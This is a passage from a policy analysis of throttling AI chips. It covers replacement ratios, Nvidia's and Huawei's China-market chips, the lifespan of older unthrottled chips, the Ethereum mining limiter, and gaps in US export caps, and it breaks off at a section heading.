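Forty throttled chips generate only 115 tokens a second for a conversation, compared with 155 on eight unthrottled chips, although the replacement ratio implies that the two speeds should match. The throttled speed peaks at about 130 tokens a second with roughly 75 chips, then declines as more are added. Under these assumptions, no number of throttled chips can give a conversation the speed it had on the original eight.

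The throttle cuts each chip's memory speed by 80%, but it cuts the highest possible single-stream speed by only about 45%, because that speed falls roughly with the cube root of f. An owner with enough chips can recover a good part of the loss. If the throttle also made each exchange between chips take five times as long, both terms of the formula would grow fivefold, and the top speed would drop to about 47 tokens a second however many chips the owner bought. A throttle meant to limit the speed of individual agents should therefore also slow the communication between chips, mainly by lengthening the delay of each exchange, which matters more than the amount of data a link can carry.

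Real systems are slower than this because the formula leaves out the fixed delay in starting each exchange and assumes short conversations. But engineers keep finding ways to speed up the exchanges. Taneja and colleagues propose a method that shortens them by up to 52%, and it made the small Llama model 18.6% faster on eight chips.

The owner can also speed up conversations by serving fewer of them at once. In the same tests, the time per token rose by more than 3.5 times when a group of eight H200s went from one conversation to 256. After a fivefold slowdown, an owner who had been serving 256 at a time could switch to one at a time and bring each conversation back to about 70% of its old speed. But the owner would then need 256 groups of chips to serve the conversations that one group served before. Restoring the speed of each conversation can therefore take far more chips than restoring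 the total rate, and a throttle still constrains fast agents to some extent even when nobody limits the number of chips.

### Nvidia's reduced chips for China

US export controls have led to several attempts to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the original chips' memory bandwidth and their speed on the arithmetic used for AI.

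In a fleet that runs many separate model copies, a chip with slower links, such as the H800, has nearly the same total rate as the original, so the replacement ratio is barely above 1. The cut in link speed was meant to hinder training, where chips exchange far more data, but even there it had limited effect. According to IFP, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US blocked it in October 2023, under new rules based on arithmetic speed regardless of link speed.

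Nvidia then made the H20, which had slower arithmetic instead of slower links, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. IFP reported in April 2025 that about 1 million were already in China and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion more. At roughly $12,000 per chip, those orders come to about 1.3 million chips.

The amount of capacity the companies were getting depends on the unit used to measure it. The middle row below uses the rates LMSYS measured for DeepSeek's models, which are only roughly comparable.

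| Measure | H20s needed to match one H100 | Their price | H100s that 1.3 million H20s would match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic speed | 6.7 | $80,000 | 194,000 |
| Tokens written per second | 3.9 | $47,000 | 331,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.84 | $10,000 | 1.55 million |

H20 buyers were paying about five times as much for arithmetic speed as the B300 would cost them, which is about $16,000 per H100-equivalent at Epoch AI's price. But the H20 was cheaper than the B300 per unit of memory bandwidth. The buyers wanted chips largely for inference and couldn't legally buy anything better from Nvidia, so it isn't surprising that they paid that much.

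One US rule did limit how many H20s could be installed together. It banned exports for use in a "supercomputer", defined by its speed and physical volume, and about 2,700 H20s were enough to qualify. IFP calculated that the three companies would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 clusters to comply, and thought this unlikely because large clusters are more efficient. That is a good argument for training, but the companies could have split up the chips for inference with little loss of efficiency, since a cluster just under the limit could still run well over a hundred copies of a model that needs 16 chips.

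Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule. Officials had stopped the H800 and then the H20 only after Chinese companies had bought them in large numbers. The government reversed its H20 decision in July 2025 and said it would grant licences, and in January 2026 it opened a route for exports of the much faster H200. IFP also noted that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 took up factory capacity that could have produced a better chip for someone else.

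### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, cannot make a chip as fast as Nvidia's, so it connects more chips in each system. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the GB200 NVL72.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
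| Dense 16-bit rate, whole system | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s | about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Dense 16-bit rate, per chip | 7.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s | about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth, relative | 2.1 | 1 |
| Power, relative | 4.1 | 1 |

An NVL72 rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so the CloudMatrix would draw a little over 500.

Each Huawei chip is just under a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, a replacement ratio of about 3.2, so about 230 of them would match the Nvidia rack. Huawei uses 384, which makes its system about 1.7 times as fast as the rack, but the system uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per operation. Patel and colleagues don't expect power to hold China back, because it has been adding generating capacity so quickly.

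The networking is more of a burden. Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper cables. Huawei's system is too spread out for copper alone, so it also uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia designed a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production, because the links made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei's links are also slower, at 400 gigabytes a second per chip compared with 900 for Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

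Larger groups bring further losses. Huawei plans a system of 8,192 chips, but according to Epoch AI, the company cannot build a network that lets that many chips communicate at full speed at once. Data between distant chips must pass through shared links, which may be congested. The system could still do well on models divided into many "experts", small sub-networks, only a few of which work on each token, because the owner can spread the experts over many weak chips and most of the messages between them are tiny.

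The approach has nevertheless gone well beyond a demonstration. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (September 2026) reported that Huawei said more than 1,000 of its 910C systems were in use. At 384 chips each, those systems would contain more than 384,000 chips.

Prices for Huawei's newer chips are close to the hypothetical example. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of a B300, and puts its 4-bit arithmetic speed at a little over a seventh of the B300's. Matching one B300's arithmetic speed would take 6.75 chips and cost about 3.4 times as much. But the 950DT has half the B300's memory bandwidth, so for work that depends on bandwidth, two of them match one B300 at the same total price.

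### Running out of chips

Huawei has shown that many weak chips can match a few strong ones in a single system. It has been much less successful at matching Nvidia's total output because it can't make enough chips.

The Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings and estimated how much power the equipment inside could use. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips the buildings probably contain. They estimate that there are 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

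That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. Cottier and Bye rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so Huawei would need around 1.5 million of them to match Colossus 2. It had sold 907,000 to all customers by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have remained well short even if it had received every one.

Electricity and floor space don't seem to be limiting the site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts its current power use at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion, and cites a report that only about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. A fourth building is due to open in December 2026. The page projects the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of Colossus 2's current total.

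The gap is even wider at the national level. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's number. Because Huawei's chips are also weaker, they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips to match Nvidia with the same mix. It already can't meet demand in China and has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

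The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor in most AI chips. US controls restrict its sale to China, and Chinese manufacturers are only starting to produce it in volume. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on a foreign stockpile that should run out this year.

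Imports would increase China's computing power faster than domestic production would. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s exported to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than the country could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### From weak chips to throttled ones

Huawei's chips are slow because of how they are made, whereas a throttled chip is a fast chip whose speed has been limited. The replacement ratio, the extra racks and links, and the delay when one model copy spans many chips apply to both. Huawei's power figures are a less reliable guide to throttled chips. Its chips use more electricity per operation partly because they come from older manufacturing processes, while a throttled chip's power use depends on how the throttle works. Unlike Huawei's chips, a throttled chip could also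 regain its lost capacity if the throttle failed.

Huawei's supply problem is the part of the comparison that applies least to throttled Nvidia chips. A 910C is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip of 2026, throttled to a fifth of its speed, would be equivalent to 0.78. An owner of throttled Nvidia chips would therefore have hardware about as fast as Huawei's, but could draw on an output of 5.9 million chips a year instead of 1.5 million. Export controls on memory and chipmaking equipment roughly limit the number of chips Huawei can make, even though no rule sets a limit. Throttled Nvidia chips would have no such limit unless a regulator added one.

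A limit that depends on scarcity may also loosen over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei would still be far behind, because Nvidia is getting more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory. But if a throttle held Nvidia's chips at a fixed speed, that advantage would stop growing, and the number of chips each side could make would matter more.

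## Older chips that have no throttle

A rule that puts a throttle in every new AI chip doesn't slow the chips that people already own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Petrie, who has designed an off-switch for AI chips, as saying that a new chip takes years to develop and that replacing the chips already in use takes even longer. The paper also cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to build controls into their chips, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of those chips to be in use. Older chips could therefore supply much of the world's inference for five to eight years after a government decides to act.

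### The stock that a new rule would exempt

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company revenues, prices and analyst reports. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly figures from 2022 to late 2025. An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of one H100.

| Chips | Number sold (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2% |
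| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 24% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 35% |
| Google TPUs | 5.7 | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 3.5 | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | |

Nvidia's and Google's figures stop around the end of October. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales for all of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were probably running at the end of the year, if chips take three months to install.

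The stock has grown a lot since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, Epoch AI) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that trend held through 2026, sales would add about 29 million H100-equivalents that year and bring the total to around 49 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that some 60 large sites account for 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed computing power. That implies a world total of 44 million as early as July, which is probably too high because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

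The stock of exempt chips would keep growing while chip firms developed the throttle. If development took only 18 months from the end of 2026, the stock would roughly double in that time even if quarterly sales stopped growing, and almost quadruple if sales stayed on trend. Buyers who knew the start date would also have a reason to buy extra chips beforehand.

Peak arithmetic speed probably overstates what the oldest chips contribute. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power. Assuming that no chips retired and that better software didn't speed them up, the chips in use at the start of the year would make up 38% of the year-end total by raw computing power, but only 22% by inference capacity.

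Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so its count leaves out the idle graphics processors that some networks borrow in homes, offices and universities (Fortune, 2025). These networks are slower than a data center, but a rule on new AI chips wouldn't apply to them either.

### How long AI chips last

About 9% of AI chips fail each year, according to David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025). He thinks a chip is useful for 18 to 24 months of training and then another five years of inference. Another estimate in the same article is that AI chips have a physical life of five to ten years but an economic life of only three to five.

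Other evidence suggests that they last longer. Goedecke, a software engineer, found a forum comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, which is under 4% a year. He also notes that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia's finance chief made a similar statement in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) about chips the company shipped six years earlier. All three companies benefit if investors think chips last a long time, and none gave the share that had failed.

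Investors disagree about how fast the hardware loses its value. SiliconANGLE describes six years as the emerging accounting standard for large cloud companies. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports that a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks the hardware can be worthless in as little as three. A regulator should care more about whether the chips still work, because a chip that was a bad investment can keep generating tokens for years, as long as those tokens earn more than the electricity costs.

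Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in scientific papers, which give another indication of how long chips stay in use. Mentions of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, were flat in 2026, while mentions of its 2017 predecessor, the V100, fell by 34%. Universities may keep hardware longer than companies do, but IFP found that even for training leading models, older generations have stayed in use for roughly four years.

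Competition from better chips is usually what ends a chip's life. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers the resale price of the old one. New chips also do more work per watt, so an owner with a fixed power supply can earn more by replacing old chips. Once a chip's electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns, its resale value falls to almost nothing.

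### What the old chips still supply

The inference rate that the old stock can still supply after t years is:

old supply = n × c × s

Here n is the number of old chips at the start, c is the full rate of each, and s is the share still in service. If a fixed fraction d of the remaining chips drops out every year, then s = (1 − d)^t after t years.

| Lost each year | Left after five years | Time until half remain |
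| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 82% | 17 years |
| 10% | 59% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 33% | 3.1 years |

Suppose a party owns 100,000 old chips that each generate 1,000 tokens a second, and loses 10% of the remaining chips each year. After 6.6 years, half are left, and together they generate 50 million tokens a second. If a throttle limits new chips to 100 tokens a second, the party would need 500,000 new chips to match the 50,000 old ones.

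Suppose the party also buys 50,000 throttled chips every year and loses 10% of them a year, the same rate as the old chips. After ten years it has about 310,000 throttled chips, which supply 31 million tokens a second, and 35,000 old chips, which supply 35 million. The fleet's total rate is still two-thirds of what it was at the start, although each new chip runs 90% slower than an old one.

No chipmaker could introduce a throttle as early as the start of 2027. Even if every new chip worldwide were throttled to a tenth of its speed from then on, sales stayed at their estimated 2026 level, and 10% of chips were lost each year, older chips would still supply almost three-quarters of the world's capacity at the end of 2031.

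A fixed annual loss is a simplification. With sales growing 2.5 times a year, about 84% of the stock is less than two years old. If every chip ran for exactly six years, that 84% would still be in service four years after the rule began, and all of it would be gone two years later. Real fleets probably follow a path between this late, steep drop and the smooth curve of a fixed annual loss.

### Why a throttle keeps old chips running

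These loss rates come from a market in which new chips are much better than old ones. A throttle on new chips would shrink that advantage, so owners would retire their old chips more slowly.

In the earlier example of a throttle that cuts speed to a fifth, five throttled chips cost $128,400 to buy and power for four years. One unthrottled chip with four years of life left would do the same work with $4,200 of electricity. A buyer who needed that capacity would save money by buying the older chip for anything up to about $124,000, about three times its original price of $40,000. With two years left, it would be worth up to about $62,000. Actual prices would be lower if many buyers chose to use less capacity, but old chips would no longer lose most of their value whenever a new generation came out.

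The throttle also weakens the case for retiring old chips to save power. The table compares arithmetic speed per watt, using the rated power that Epoch AI lists for each chip. The figure for the throttled B200 is based on the earlier assumption that a chip running at a fifth of its normal speed draws 40% of its normal power.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Power (watts) | TFLOP/s per watt |
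| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 990 | 700 | 1.41 |
| B200, unthrottled | 2,250 | 1,200 | 1.88 |
| B200, throttled to a fifth | 450 | 480 | 0.94 |

An owner short of power would normally replace H100s with B200s to get a third more computing from the same supply, but throttled B200s would provide a third less than the H100s. Even the A100 provides only 17% less computing per watt than the throttled B200, so an owner would have little reason to scrap it. Repairs would be more worthwhile, and owners might keep broken chips for parts. If these changes cut the share of old chips lost each year from 20% to 10%, the share left after five years would rise from 33% to 59%.

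Some older chips have stayed in use even without a throttle. Amazon still runs its A100s, and scarcity is probably one reason. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and Epoch AI reports that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Nobody has yet throttled new AI chips while leaving older ones unthrottled, but Nvidia did something close to it with graphics cards in 2021. Until September 2022, miners earned ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network, by doing a repetitive calculation called hashing, mostly on graphics cards. The network's hash rate, the total number of these calculations per second, corresponds to the total inference rate of a fleet. Mining machines, like separate copies of a model, need almost no connection to each other.

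Miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't find any. In February 2021, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, while games still ran at full speed. In May it began adding the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, and in June it launched the 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti with it. A limited RTX 3080 computed about 50 million hashes a second or slightly fewer, down from nearly 100 million.

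The limit left out a lot of hardware. Nvidia didn't apply it to its top card, the RTX 3090, or to any card it had already sold, including the RTX 3080s it had been selling since the previous September. AMD's cards had no limit. Nvidia also sold about $550 million worth of special mining processors in the year to January 2022.

Card prices fell in mid-2021 but soon rose again. The German hardware site 3DCenter found Nvidia's then-current cards selling for about three times their list price in mid-May 2021 and about one and a half times in July. Prices were back to nearly double list price by the end of the year and fell to around list price only in the summer of 2022. On the second-hand market, cards without the limiter sold for more than limited versions of the same model, and one would expect the same of unthrottled AI chips.

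The network's hash rate rose from roughly 300 trillion hashes a second at the start of 2021 to 600 trillion when Nvidia extended the limit in May, according to Etherscan, a site that records Ethereum data. The rate dipped that June, peaked at about 1,100 trillion in May 2022, and was still close to 900 trillion when mining ended. Miners recovered part of the speed they had lost to the limit in 2021 and all of it by May 2022.

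The growth from 600 to 1,100 trillion equals the output of about 5 million unlimited RTX 3080s, or 10 million limited ones. So limiting each new card, but not the number of cards, didn't stop the total from nearly doubling within a year.

It's much harder to tell whether the hash rate would have grown even faster without the limit. The price of ether affected both card prices and mining. It fell by about half between mid-May and late June 2021, rose to a record of around $4,800 in November, and had fallen below $1,100 by June 2022. Card prices followed a similar path. China's crackdown on mining caused much of the dip in hash rate in June 2021, just as the limited cards were arriving in shops. There was also a worldwide chip shortage, and some miners used specialized machines instead of graphics cards.

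AI chips also differ from mining cards in several ways. The limit only halved a card's mining speed, while a throttle that cut new AI chips to a tenth of their speed would make old chips far more valuable. Gamers bought the limited cards, but throttled AI chips have few buyers outside AI. Miners also shared a roughly fixed pool of rewards, so each new card reduced what the others earned. AI companies don't share such a pool, so they may have a stronger incentive to keep adding capacity.

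### What a regulator can do about old chips

A firmware update could throttle old chips in place. The H100 already checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and Nvidia could in principle write an update that uses the chip's built-in counters to hold it below a cap. But the owner has to install the update, and can keep the old firmware to preserve full speed. An H100 can report its firmware to an outside verifier, but this helps only with chips the regulator knows about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the existing counters as the weakest basis for controls against a determined owner, because they were designed for debugging.

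Updates would work best at large cloud companies, which have reputations and contracts to protect. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so these five companies could throttle most of the stock. However, Google and Amazon design many of the chips they use, so they would be writing updates that slow down their own computing. Those chips make up over a quarter of the total in the table of sales.

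Buying back and destroying old chips removes their capacity for good but is expensive. At the prices Epoch AI lists, buyers paid about $240 billion for the Nvidia chips in the sales table. A voluntary scheme also tends to attract the wrong chips, because owners will first sell those that are broken or about to be retired. A throttle on new chips raises the price at which owners will sell the good chips they already own. In the earlier example, that price could triple, so a government planning a buyback should agree on prices before announcing the throttle.

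Trading old chips for throttled ones costs less money, but it uses factory capacity. Exchanging 4.3 million H100s and H200s one for one would take 73% of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026. If the new chips were throttled to a tenth of the old rate, owners would lose 90% of their capacity and would demand compensation. If the regulator instead offered ten throttled chips for each old one, owners would lose no capacity, but the total rate wouldn't fall, and the exchange would take more than seven years of Nvidia's output.

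Counting old chips at their full rate doesn't require changing the chips. If a party may own chips with a total rate equal to 10,000 old ones, it can have 10,000 old chips, 100,000 throttled chips or a mixture. Each old chip it keeps takes the place of ten throttled ones, which removes much of the advantage that the throttle gave old chips. This only works if there is a limit on chips and a complete list of the old ones. It also gives owners more reason to hide old chips, since each undeclared one provides as much capacity as ten undeclared throttled chips. Owners who start above the limit will ask for an exemption, and a permanent exemption would undo the rule.

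Moving old chips to monitored sites, as some treaty proposals would require, makes them easier to count. Much of the stock is already concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Inspectors could visit the large sites today, but inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. Software could also check the reported locations of H100s by timing their replies to trusted servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that this would cost less than $1 million over several years.

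Monitoring a site doesn't reduce the total inference rate unless the operator also has to limit how much the chips are used. Owners can also avoid the rule by keeping chips at small sites, because inference works almost as well on scattered hardware.

Counting old chips at their full rate looks like the best starting point, because it covers chips that nobody can update and doesn't depend on owners agreeing to sell. Firmware updates could then let cloud companies keep more of their old chips within the same allowance, and buybacks could focus on smaller owners whom inspectors would struggle to reach. Whichever remedy a government chooses, it should register the old chips before it announces a throttle, while they are still losing value and their owners have less reason to hide them.

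## Writing a limit on chips: units, total performance and whose chips count

Counting old chips at their full rate only works if there is a limit to count them against. A government that writes one has to choose a unit, such as the number of chips or their combined performance, and decide which chips belong to the same party. Most existing limits are in US export rules, which restrict what companies may ship to China or rent out to Chinese customers. The drafters of those rules faced the same problems, though they weren't thinking about throttles.

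### Half of what US customers bought

A limit on the number of chips needs to be paired with a limit on each chip's speed, because otherwise buyers will fill their allowance with the fastest chips they can find. The Bureau of Industry and Security set both limits in its January 2026 rule. The ceilings for each chip are a TPP of 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 gigabytes a second.

A chip has to stay under both ceilings. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, has "or" where the rule has "and". The difference matters for an unusual chip such as Cerebras's WSE-3, which has a TPP of about a million but very little bandwidth of the kind the rule counts. It would easily pass an "or" test but fail the actual rule.

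The rule then caps the volume of each product exported to China and Macau at 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The rule's introduction compares shipments of the product, while the binding text compares total TPP. The two give the same answer for a single chip model, because every unit has the same TPP. The count runs from the product's first shipment to US customers to the date of the licence application, so each US sale permanently raises the allowance.

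Nvidia doesn't publish the sales figures needed to calculate the allowance. McGuire cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, and probably another 2 million H100s. Half of that is about 1 million H200s and potentially 1 million H100s. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Egan and Sanders, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for H200s. It takes 2 million as worldwide sales and assumes that 85% went to US customers, which makes half of US sales 850,000.

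Because the cap applies to each product, the total depends on how many products qualify:

total allowed = ½ × (US shipments of product 1 + US shipments of product 2 + …)

AMD's MI325X also meets the ceilings, and CNAS calculates that including it raises the total to the equivalent of 890,000 H200s. Adding the H100 and the other newly eligible chips would bring the total to 2.3 million. CNAS doubts that the government will approve these additional chips, because the 25% tariff it introduced alongside the rule covers only the H200 and the MI325X.

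A seller could raise the total further by launching more products just under the ceilings and selling them in the United States first. The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale there in January 2026, which seems to prevent this, but the binding text doesn't repeat that condition.

The allowance for existing products should rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then flatten as US customers move to newer models, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026). The bigger risk is that a later government raises the ceilings. McGuire calculates that applying the same formula to Nvidia's GB300 could let China buy 2.5 million of them in 2027, which would increase the computing power China installs that year by over 1,000% compared with relying on its own chips.

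This kind of cap would have odd results for throttled chips. If Nvidia made a throttled model only for export, the cap would allow no sales to China, because it is set at half of US sales and the model would have none. If the throttle applied to every new chip, US customers would probably buy more chips to make up the lost speed, and every two extra chips they bought would allow one more to go to China. The formula keeps China's purchases below US purchases but doesn't limit how many chips either country can buy in total.

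### 75,000 chips per company

The January rule also doesn't specify how many chips one Chinese company may have. *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, a March 2026 Bloomberg report by Hawkins and King, describes a plan discussed by US officials to let each company buy up to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards the same limit. Total shipments could still reach a million. The plan would have given Alibaba and ByteDance less than half of what they had told Nvidia they wanted.

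According to Hawkins and King, 75,000 of these chips would fill a mid-size data center of about 100 megawatts. The chips' combined 16-bit speed is 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about three-quarters of Aguirre's ceiling for a single AI system.

Counting an H200 and an MI325X as one chip each favours the MI325X, which is faster. AMD rates it at about 1,307 TFLOP/s, 32% more than the H200, and its memory bandwidth is 25% higher. A company that filled its allowance with AMD chips would have the arithmetic speed of 99,000 H200s. The difference is small here only because both chips must stay under the same two ceilings.

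The plan became policy in May. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that the Commerce Department approved about ten buyers for up to 75,000 H200s each, 750,000 in all. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, as well as distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Distributors presumably pass their chips on, so an AI company that had used up its own allowance might get more through a distributor, unless the licences count chips against the end user. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives a higher total, from records that a House committee released in November. These cover approvals of Nvidia and AMD chips up to May, all marked as not shipped. The total is higher probably because the records include other buyers or products.

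Few chips arrived, mostly because of China's own government, which told companies to hold back. In July, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), it was planning to let them import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, to be used only for training, and to make them run inference on Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. The article says the Financial Times puts the US cap at 100,000 per company, a figure no other source supports.

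*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. IAPS's estimate of what the 25% fee could raise implies a price of about $30,000 per chip, so those sales would come to around 80,000 chips across all buyers. The US cap of 75,000 chips per company has therefore probably never stopped a sale, and nobody knows how well it would work if companies tried to get around it.

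### Adding up performance

A limit on total performance avoids treating unlike chips as equal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, introduced such a limit for data centers outside the United States that serve customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Anyone who sends advanced chips to such a data center needs a licence if they know it will provide these customers with a "significant volume" of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

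Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that fit under the threshold.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips under the threshold | Their total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2,700 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2,500 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,403 | 4,900 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 | 20,300 |

The chips in each row have a combined arithmetic speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, three-quarters of the level at which Aguirre would require a cluster to request permission to keep computing. But the H20s have eight times the memory bandwidth of the H100s. At the rates LMSYS measured for DeepSeek's models, the H100s would generate 2.1 million tokens a second and the H20s 3.6 million. The H20s' advantage would be larger if the chips served only a few users at a time, when bandwidth matters most.

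One way to fix this is to limit total bandwidth as well. If a party were limited to 12 million TPP and to 2,536 terabytes a second, the bandwidth of 757 H100s, it could have only 634 H20s. That may be too strict for a fleet that serves many users at once, where an H20 generates about a quarter as many tokens as an H100. A regulator who cared mainly about total output could instead score each chip model by its measured token rate, but would have to update the scores as software improved.

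TPP has another drawback when combined with a throttle, because it measures only peak arithmetic speed. An H100 with the memory throttle that Ma and Forzani simulated would still score 15,832, so a party with 757 of them would use up the whole allowance even if each generated tokens at a fifth of its normal speed. With a throttle on arithmetic, the regulator would have to decide whether the capped speed counts as the peak. If it did, a party could have 3,789 H100s running at a fifth of full speed, and those chips would have five times the permitted performance if their throttles failed.

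### Chips that don't count

The figure of 5,067 H20s is hypothetical, because the H20 appears to fall outside the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips in export class 3A090, apart from memory chips, along with computers and related products that contain them. The thresholds for that class date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They depend on TPP and on performance density, which is roughly the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip is in the class if any of these is true:

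- its TPP is at least 4,800
- its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it falls just outside all three thresholds. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) points out that this was deliberate. The government stopped H20 sales to China in 2025 without changing these thresholds.

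A data center with only H20s could therefore serve Chinese companies without a licence under the November rule, however many it had. In a mixed data center, the Bureau might still count the H20s' TPP toward the threshold along with that of the other chips.

The same gap could undermine a rule that combines a throttle on each chip with a limit on the number of chips. An H100 whose arithmetic runs at 15% of full speed would have a TPP of 2,375 and a density of 2.9, almost the same as an H20. If the regulator classified the chip by its capped speed, it would drop out of class 3A090 and stop counting towards the total. An owner could then install 100,000 of them, with a combined TPP of nearly 20 times the threshold. A regulator who combines the two limits therefore has to count every AI chip, including slow ones.

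### The allowances of the AI Diffusion Rule

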